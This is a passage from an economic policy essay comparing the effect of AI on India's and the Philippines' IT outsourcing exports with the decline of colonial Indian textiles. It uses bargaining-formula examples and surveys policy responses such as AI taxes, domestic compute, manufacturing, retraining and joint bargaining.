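India and the Philippines govern themselves, which is the clearest difference from colonial India. They can tax, subsidise and train workers as they choose, though India abolished its levies on foreign digital services while seeking an American trade deal. But self-government helps them as exporters less than it would have helped India's weavers, because they cannot tax the AI that American clients use in the United States.

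### Exporting more and keeping less

Under the bargaining formula, an exporter's sales can rise while its country earns less. Suppose an Indian firm fixes software faults for an American bank. Each fix would cost the bank $100 if its own staff did the work, so *v* is 100. The same fix costs the Indian firm $60 in engineers' time, so *c* is 60. If the two sides split the gain equally, the price is $80.

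An AI service then offers to do the work for $60 a fix, including the cost of checking it. The Indian firm adopts AI as well, which cuts its labour cost to $30 but adds $14 in fees to an American AI company, so *c* falls to 44. The new price is

44 + ½(60 − 44) = 52

At this price the bank orders 1,600 fixes instead of 1,000.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | $80,000 | $83,200 |
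| Fees to the American AI company | $0 | $22,400 |
| Engineers' pay | $60,000 | $48,000 |
| Indian firm's profit | $20,000 | $12,800 |
| Total kept in India | $80,000 | $60,800 |

Exports rise by 4%, but India keeps 24% less. The firm also needs a fifth fewer engineering hours. The bank would have to order about 2,100 fixes for India to keep as much as before.

Cutting costs with AI may not help the firm much if its rivals do the same. Suppose the bank's best alternative is another Indian firm that has the same costs and would do the work at cost to win the contract. Switching would cost the bank $10 a fix, so it will pay its current supplier at most $10 more than the rival's price.

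| Who uses AI | *c* | *v* | Price | Profit per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $60 | $70 | $65 | $5 |
| Only the current supplier | $44 | $70 | $57 | $13 |
| Both firms | $44 | $54 | $49 | $5 |

Once both firms have AI, the bank receives the entire $16 saving. Similarly, the flying shuttle helped only weavers who were faster than their neighbours.

A fixed price delays this until the contract ends, but Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that clients are increasingly reopening contracts before renewal.

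The largest Indian IT firms bear most of the pressure, while mid-sized ones are growing faster, according to a report by the brokerage Kotak, cited in ANI's *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). One likely reason is that a smaller firm can win new clients with a low AI-based price, while a large firm that matches the price earns less on its existing work.

The large Indian IT firms are still profitable. ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) puts their operating margin at about 16.3% in the quarter to June 2026, though wage rises and price competition were squeezing it despite help from a weaker rupee.

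### How AI differs from a cotton mill

Indian merchants who wanted a mill had to raise the money, ship the machines from Britain and train people to run them. An outsourcing firm can rent the same AI model as its biggest rival and start using it within months. This makes it easier for small firms to catch up, but it also shortens any lead they gain. Unlike a mill owner who had finished paying for a machine, an outsourcing firm must also keep paying its supplier for as long as it uses the model.

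Workers now have less time to adjust as well. Hand spinning took most of the nineteenth century to disappear in India, so part of the decline could happen through young women never taking it up. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption double every few months. Clients' old computer systems slow the change, but probably not to the pace at which hand spinning declined.

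AI may also take the jobs that displaced workers would move into. Many British spinners could become weavers because there was no good weaving machine yet. But AI can do parts of programming, bookkeeping and translation at the same time. A call-centre agent who cannot move into bookkeeping has less reason to refuse a pay cut, which means a lower *c* in the formula.

Plenty of other jobs will remain. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, which uses data from 25 countries with a combined 3.5 billion people, finds that AI could do less of the work in low-income countries because more of it is manual or done face to face. But many of these jobs pay less than outsourcing. India also has no large unemployment insurance scheme (Gupta and Singh, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation*), so people who lose their jobs may have to take whatever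 work they can find.

The World Bank paper also predicts that AI will spread more slowly in many developing countries, partly because of poor access to electricity and the internet. That offers outsourcing workers little protection, because their clients in rich countries decide how quickly to adopt AI.

Exports matter far more to outsourcing than they did to Indian weaving. Foreign buyers took perhaps 5% of India's cloth at the peak, but they account for most of India's software and back-office revenue. IT employs only about 1% of India's workers, according to The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026). But Miller cites an estimate that each new technology job in India creates three or four others. If each lost technology job eliminates as many, 4 to 5% of India's jobs depend on the industry.

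Software exports also help India pay for imported goods. Mint puts the country's goods trade deficit at over $300 billion and warns that a sharp slowdown in IT exports could cause the rupee to collapse and force up interest rates. A weaker rupee would make India's remaining exports cheaper for foreign buyers, which would limit the damage. The Philippines has fewer alternatives, because outsourcing makes up most of its service exports.

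In a column for ThePrint, Mukherjee estimates that India's data centres could earn almost $19 billion a year by 2030 from running AI for foreign customers, which is less than a tenth of the country's current software exports. The estimate assumes that prices stay at $2 per million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, but AI prices have been falling fast. As Mukherjee says, this income would not replace the lost coding jobs.

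### Who has drawn the parallel

Most published comparisons between Indian textiles and outsourcing rely on the technology account. The best known, *Here's why India should look back 300 years* (Mukherjee, 2024), draws on Acemoglu and Johnson. It notes that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and 300 hours by 1795, and that handloom weavers' real wages later collapsed.

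The spinning comparison gets the direction right but exaggerates the change for ordinary yarn. It implies that a pound of yarn took 500 hours to spin, while the estimates in Nagar's collection average 54, so it can only describe very fine yarn. Weavers' wages collapsed in Britain, but the reported earnings of Indian weavers did not fall on average. Indian hand spinners would be a better comparison, since they lost both pay and work.

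Mukherjee also wrote in June 2024 that India's outsourcing industry was shrinking, but its exports have grown since. The most useful question in the column is how customers, outsourcing firms, shareholders and employees will divide the gains from AI. Mukherjee criticises the firms for paying dividends and buying back shares instead of investing in AI.

Deshmukh (2025), in *Is GenAI causing a Manchester moment for IT services?*, makes a similar case but conflates spinning with weaving. Arkwright's machines only spun yarn, so at first they threatened spinners, not weavers. Deshmukh also compares revenue per employee, which is $50,000–60,000 at big Indian IT firms and $1.9 million at Google. Much of that gap comes from the difference between selling people's time and selling products, so it doesn't show how AI will affect either business. "If we keep selling cheap outsourcing, AI will eat our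 lunch," says a start-up founder quoted in Business Today's *'Textile-like decline in AI era'* (2025), stating the popular version of the argument.

The main argument of the Under Development essay matches the technology account, though the essay does not discuss colonial history. A cheaper machine limits what poor countries can charge for their work, and they lose a way to grow through exports. This is the most convincing version of that account because it does not depend on what happened to weavers. The essay's evidence on hiring is weaker because the comparison starts from a boom.

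UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) also treats technology as the cause of the gap between rich and poor countries. Its claim that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800 is wrong for Britain and India. India's output per head was already only 38% of Britain's in 1757, according to figures by the economist Angus Maddison that Miller reproduces.

Miller gives more weight to political power and trade policy, blaming the East India Company's monopoly, manipulated tariffs and colonial control. Those conditions mostly do not exist today. Miller also argues that Britain had a first-mover advantage, which could recur. In the underlying economic model, the leader commits to a large output, which lowers the price and makes it unprofitable for a follower to produce as much. If the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing, two equal rivals make about 33 units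 each, but a leader makes 50 and the follower makes 25. The model fits Lancashire badly because its many competing mills could not jointly commit to an output. It fits AI somewhat better because a few companies make most of the leading AI models.

Gupta and Singh adapt the "drain of wealth", Dadabhai Naoroji's term for the transfer of India's surplus to Britain. In their "digital drain", Indians supply data, American companies train AI on it, and Indians pay to use the result. They compare this to Britain taking Indian cotton and selling back cloth. But until the American Civil War, Lancashire's mills used Indian cotton only as a last resort. Data also differs from cotton because an Indian company can still use it after an American one has. Their argument is stronger on the payments for AI, which would matter most if they grew faster than Indian firms' earnings from using it.

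## What the historical record says about policy

A policy can save an industry without protecting its workers, and the reverse is also possible. Japan won much of the world's cotton trade while its hand spinners lost their work. India's limits on mills after 1947 kept millions of people weaving while the country's share of the world cotton textile market fell. The table therefore gives each response two grades for historical support.

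| Response | Keeping industry and exports | Protecting workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid adoption and technical learning | Strong | Weak |
| Domestic or shared ownership of computing and models | Mixed | Weak |
| Tariffs and digital taxes | Mixed | Weak |
| Reserving work for people | Weak | Mixed |
| Manufacturing and other new exports | Mixed | Mixed |
| Retraining and income support | Weak | Mixed |
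| Joint bargaining by exporting countries | Weak | Weak |

A weak grade can mean that a policy failed or that nobody tried it on a large scale.

The bargaining formula shows who would gain from each response. In the earlier example, an Indian firm fixes software faults for an American bank, which could instead use an AI service for $60 a fix (*v*). The firm's cost (*c*) is $44, of which $30 pays engineers and $14 goes to an American AI company. The first row shows the result if the firm and the bank split the gain equally, and each later row changes one thing. All figures are in dollars per fix.

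| Change | *v* | *c* | Price | Firm's profit | Engineers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 44 | 52 | 8 | 30 |
| The firm learns to use a fifth less labour | 60 | 38 | 49 | 11 | 24 |
| A domestic AI supplier halves the fees | 60 | 37 | 48.50 | 11.50 | 30 |
| India taxes AI fees at 20% | 60 | 46.80 | 53.40 | 6.60 | 30 |
| An American tax raises the rival AI service's price to $66 | 66 | 44 | 55 | 11 | 30 |
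| Better jobs elsewhere push up engineers' pay | 60 | 48 | 54 | 6 | 34 |
| Exporters bargain together and raise *b* to 3/4 | 60 | 44 | 56 | 12 | 30 |

Only better jobs elsewhere raise the engineers' pay, and the firm's profit falls as a result.

### Adopting AI quickly

In its 2026 plan for technology services, NITI Aayog sets a revenue target of $750–850 billion for 2035, $250–300 billion more than it expects on current trends. It wants firms to make their work at least 70% more efficient, charge for results and spend 1–2% of revenue on research and development. At today's revenue, that research would cost firms $2.7–5.3 billion a year. It also wants the government to organise trade missions to Japan, Germany and the Middle East. New customers there would give firms an alternative to American clients, which would raise *c*.

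Bombay's merchants became major yarn exporters by buying British machines, with almost no tariff protection. Japanese industries that could learn the most from translated manuals grew faster than others. In both places, though, firms could sell to large markets and improve on what they had bought. Indian mills later lost ground to Japanese mills that kept raising output per worker.

Governments may have to pay for some of the learning. Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite a global survey in which only 23% of workers had received AI training from their employer. Firms with high staff turnover have little reason to train people who will soon leave, just as Japanese publishers had little reason to pay for translations that rivals could paraphrase. For the Philippines, Bjurman Bergman and Wang recommend teaching logic and AI skills in high schools and asking the foreign firms already there which higher-skilled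 services the country could sell.

Fast adoption may still reduce employment. Suppose NITI Aayog's 70% gain means that each task needs 70% less labour, and that prices stay the same. Reaching the middle of the revenue target would then leave about 9% fewer jobs than today. Under NITI Aayog's forecast, in which revenue only doubles, 39% of jobs would disappear. If the gain instead means that each worker completes 70% more tasks, employment would grow by 78% at the middle of the target and by 20% under the forecast. Lower prices would mean more tasks, and so more jobs, for the same revenue.

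Competition passed most of the flying shuttle's benefit on to buyers, and the same could happen with AI. Displaced workers may also find few jobs outside the export industry that use their AI skills. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) finds that AI use in developing economies has spread little beyond a small group of professionals.

### Owning computing power and models

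Nearly half the budget of the IndiaAI Mission pays for computing power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). By mid-2026 the programme's website listed more than 38,000 AI chips. Start-ups and researchers could rent them at taxpayer-subsidised rates of about 67 to 95 US cents an hour (Outlook Respawn, *India GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags*).

Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that India's domestic computing capacity is badly underused despite the low rates, and that Indian efforts to build leading models from scratch have run into obstacles. Experts quoted in Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026) say that cheap chips alone will not close the gap in ability.

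A weaker domestic model could still insure against price increases. If the American AI company in the example doubled its fee to $28, the Indian firm's cost would rise to $58 and its profit would fall to $1. If the firm could switch to a domestic service that cost $20, including the extra work of correcting mistakes, its cost would be $50, or $8 less. The American company would then have little reason to charge much more than $20. Buying computers to run open-weight models would provide this protection more cheaply than building a new model.

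The textile record supports owning and using machines more than making them. Indian mills imported virtually all their machinery and still became large exporters. Muhammad Ali's state mills in Egypt had European machines and a captive customer in the army, but they lacked fuel and used cotton that the state could have sold abroad. A government could make the same mistake with AI by running expensive computers that few people want to use.

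Domestic ownership also does little for workers if a few investors collect the profits, as they did in Bombay. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz propose that firms receiving government help give shares to a fund owned by all citizens. In *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* (2026), Chiranjib Sen suggests lending workers money to buy their employer's shares.

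The public fund seems safer for workers, because someone who owns shares in a failing employer can lose a job and savings at once. Neither idea has a close precedent in the textile trade, and neither gives citizens a share in the American companies that may receive most of the profits from AI.

### Taxing AI

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, has proposed taxing the AI tokens that companies use and giving tax credits to firms that retrain and keep their staff (summarised in Business Today's *'AI Jobocalypse'*, 2026). Korinek and Stiglitz also argue for new sources of revenue, because automation reduces income from labour taxes just when more people need help. They favour taxing the monopoly profits of large technology companies, though multinationals can often move those profits to countries with lower taxes.

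India's current tax policy gives companies that use Indian data centres a 21-year tax holiday. In *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers* (Sangeetha G, 2026), J. B. Mohapatra, a former head of India's direct tax board, says this conflicts with taxing AI to support displaced workers.

How an AI tax affects Indian exporters depends on which country collects it. An Indian tax on AI use raises their costs, while an American one raises the price of the AI that competes with them. India could exempt AI used for exports, as many countries exempt exports from sales taxes, but it would then collect no tax on the work where it most fears job losses.

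A tariff or tax can do more for firms that sell within India. NITI Aayog puts the domestic technology market at about $40 billion, or 15% of the industry's revenue. The Napoleonic blockade helped French spinning grow, and the interruption of trade during the First World War did the same for several Indian industries. In both cases, the firms could sell at home and still had a lot to learn.

Protection can also shelter inefficient firms at consumers' expense. French cotton goods still cost more than British ones decades after the blockade, and there is little sign that the duties of the 1930s made Indian mills much more efficient. Handloom employment fell during those years because the duties protected weavers from foreign mills but not from Indian ones. That is why tariffs get a lower grade for protecting workers. A token tax could do better if the government budgeted the revenue for people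 who lost their jobs.

### Reserving work for people

Sen comes close to the idea behind India's handloom policy, though he does not propose banning AI from particular jobs. He wants AI adoption slowed enough for the state to control job losses, and he wants the state to encourage tools that assist workers instead of replacing them. He also suggests shorter working weeks.

An outright ban would do little for exports. Without AI, the Indian firm's cost would return to $60 a fix, the same as the AI service, and the bank would leave as soon as AI became any cheaper. A shorter week is more realistic. If engineers worked four days for five days' pay, their cost per fix would rise from $30 to $37.50 and the price from $52 to $55.75. The bank and the firm would each bear half of the $7.50 increase. But a rival that kept the five-day week could undercut the firm.

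The government has more room to reserve work for people when the buyers are Indian. It could require a human agent for complaints about public services, with taxpayers paying the extra wages. India's handloom restrictions preserved a great deal of work, but the work paid poorly, consumers faced higher prices, and small power-loom workshops got around the rules. Limits on AI would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors can count looms more easily than they can tell whether a clerk used a chatbot.

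Sen's preference for tools that assist workers avoids some of these drawbacks, but an AI tool that helps a call-centre agent answer calls this year may answer them alone next year. Foreign clients will also choose their own tools, whatever India encourages.

### Moving into manufacturing and other exports

Ashish Dhawan and Piyush Doshi of the Convergence Foundation, a non-profit organisation, argue in Mint that India should build up manufacturing before AI damages its software exports. They want the government to:

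- recruit 20 leading global manufacturers with custom incentives and decisions within 90 days
- cut tariffs on components, metals and machinery
- prepare industrial sites with clear land titles and utilities
- start a simpler second round of production-linked incentives, which are subsidies tied to a factory's output
- reduce licensing and inspections.

Dhawan and Doshi report that electronics production has risen 146% since 2020–21 under the first round of these subsidies, and that mobile phone exports have grown eightfold. Some of that growth might have happened anyway as companies looked for alternatives to China, and the figures measure output, not jobs. Taxpayers also fund the subsidies. Lower tariffs on inputs would reduce protection for Indian producers of metals and components, but they would help exporters just as cheap yarn helped weavers.

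In the bargaining formula, factory jobs raise *c* only for people who would take them. A call-centre recruit might take a job assembling phones, but a programmer is unlikely to. Many British hand spinners could take up weaving, but India's new mills hired mostly men and were far from most of the women who had lost income from spinning.

Manufacturing is automating too. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that poor countries can no longer rely only on labour-intensive factory exports, the route that South Korea and others took out of poverty. The FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026) describes this route as finished. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) cites a prediction that Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years, and argues that expensive machines will make it harder for countries to enter these industries.

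This objection is stronger against manufacturing as a source of jobs than as a source of exports. India makes only 2.9% of the world's factory output, so its manufacturers could grow by taking business from other countries even if factories everywhere employed fewer people. The added exports would help pay for India's imports if software sales fell.

Korinek and Stiglitz recommend looking beyond factories to farming, tourism, healthcare, education and care for the elderly. Much of this work must be done in person, so foreign AI companies would find it harder to replace. But services that Indians sell to each other earn little foreign currency, and someone in India has to be able to pay for them. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* adds that rapid change makes it hard for governments to choose the right industries. General improvements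 such as reliable electricity and faster permits are therefore safer than a large subsidy for one product.

### Retraining and income support

NITI Aayog says retraining workers and moving them into new roles could protect about 1.5 million at-risk technology jobs in India. Its proposed AI Talent Mission would offer short courses linked to particular roles. NITI Aayog also wants a national framework that tracks which jobs are declining and which are growing.

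Nasscom has asked the government for a three-year programme to help companies develop AI services and retrain their employees, according to IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). Nasscom also wants the tax deduction for new hires to cover people earning up to 100,000 rupees a month instead of 25,000, according to 林's Taiwanese news report *印度科技商會爭取三年AI轉型計畫 倡議放寬員工配股課稅* (2026).

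Taxpayers would pay for all of these measures, but different people would benefit. Money for AI products mainly helps firms. A deduction for new hires could encourage firms to take on recruits, who have suffered most so far, though it would also reward hiring that would have happened anyway. A course that leads to a better job elsewhere raises the worker's *c* and helps even if the old employer fails.

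Retraining works only if there are jobs to move into. Many Indian weavers could switch to cloth that power looms made badly, but hand spinners had no comparable alternative, so teaching them a new kind of spinning would not have helped. Call-centre agents could face the same lack of alternatives.

Income support does not depend on guessing which jobs will survive. It also raises *c*, because people with some income can refuse a very bad offer. The textile record is evidence of the need for support but not of how well it works. Spinners kept working as their pay collapsed, and nobody offered them anything like modern unemployment insurance.

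Such payments would be expensive but not impossible. Paying 300,000 rupees each to 1.5 million people for one year would cost 45,000 crore rupees, more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Korinek and Stiglitz note that governments of poor countries worry about taking such money from investment in development. For now, the two economists prefer public spending that creates jobs, such as building infrastructure and caring for the elderly, to a universal basic income.

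### Bargaining together

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that developing countries create a common competition authority, because a single government has little power over a company worth more than its country's annual output. They would model it on the European Union, which can police American technology companies more effectively than its members could alone. Such an authority could keep AI fees down, which would lower exporters' *c*. Member governments would have to fund it and accept common decisions, and they might face American retaliation.

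Sen wants India to use its presidency of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to promote an international body that sets rules for AI companies. The body would include the United States and China, whose companies sell the leading models, so it would be a poor way to bargain against them. African countries have taken a different approach with a $60 billion fund to build their own AI capabilities, according to AI Frontiers.

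Exporting countries could also agree on minimum terms for their clients, which would raise *b*. Bengal's cloth suppliers did something similar when they refused Dutch contracts in 1709. They succeeded because the Dutch needed Indian cloth and had no machine-made substitute. Bombay's mill workers also bargained effectively in the 1920s, but they could not stop customers from buying Japanese cloth. In the software example, exporters could charge no more than $60 a fix, even if they captured the entire gain.

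India may also prefer to negotiate alone. Sen thinks India is well placed to do so because American AI companies want its data, skilled workers and huge market. Rhodium Group expects India to ask for reliable access to leading models and stable tariffs in return for closer cooperation with the United States. The Philippines has less to offer and would gain more from an alliance, but any agreement on prices would have to include newer competitors. Kenya, for example, hopes to create a million outsourcing jobs in five years, and its firms could offer to do the bank's work for $50 while India and the Philippines held out for $56.
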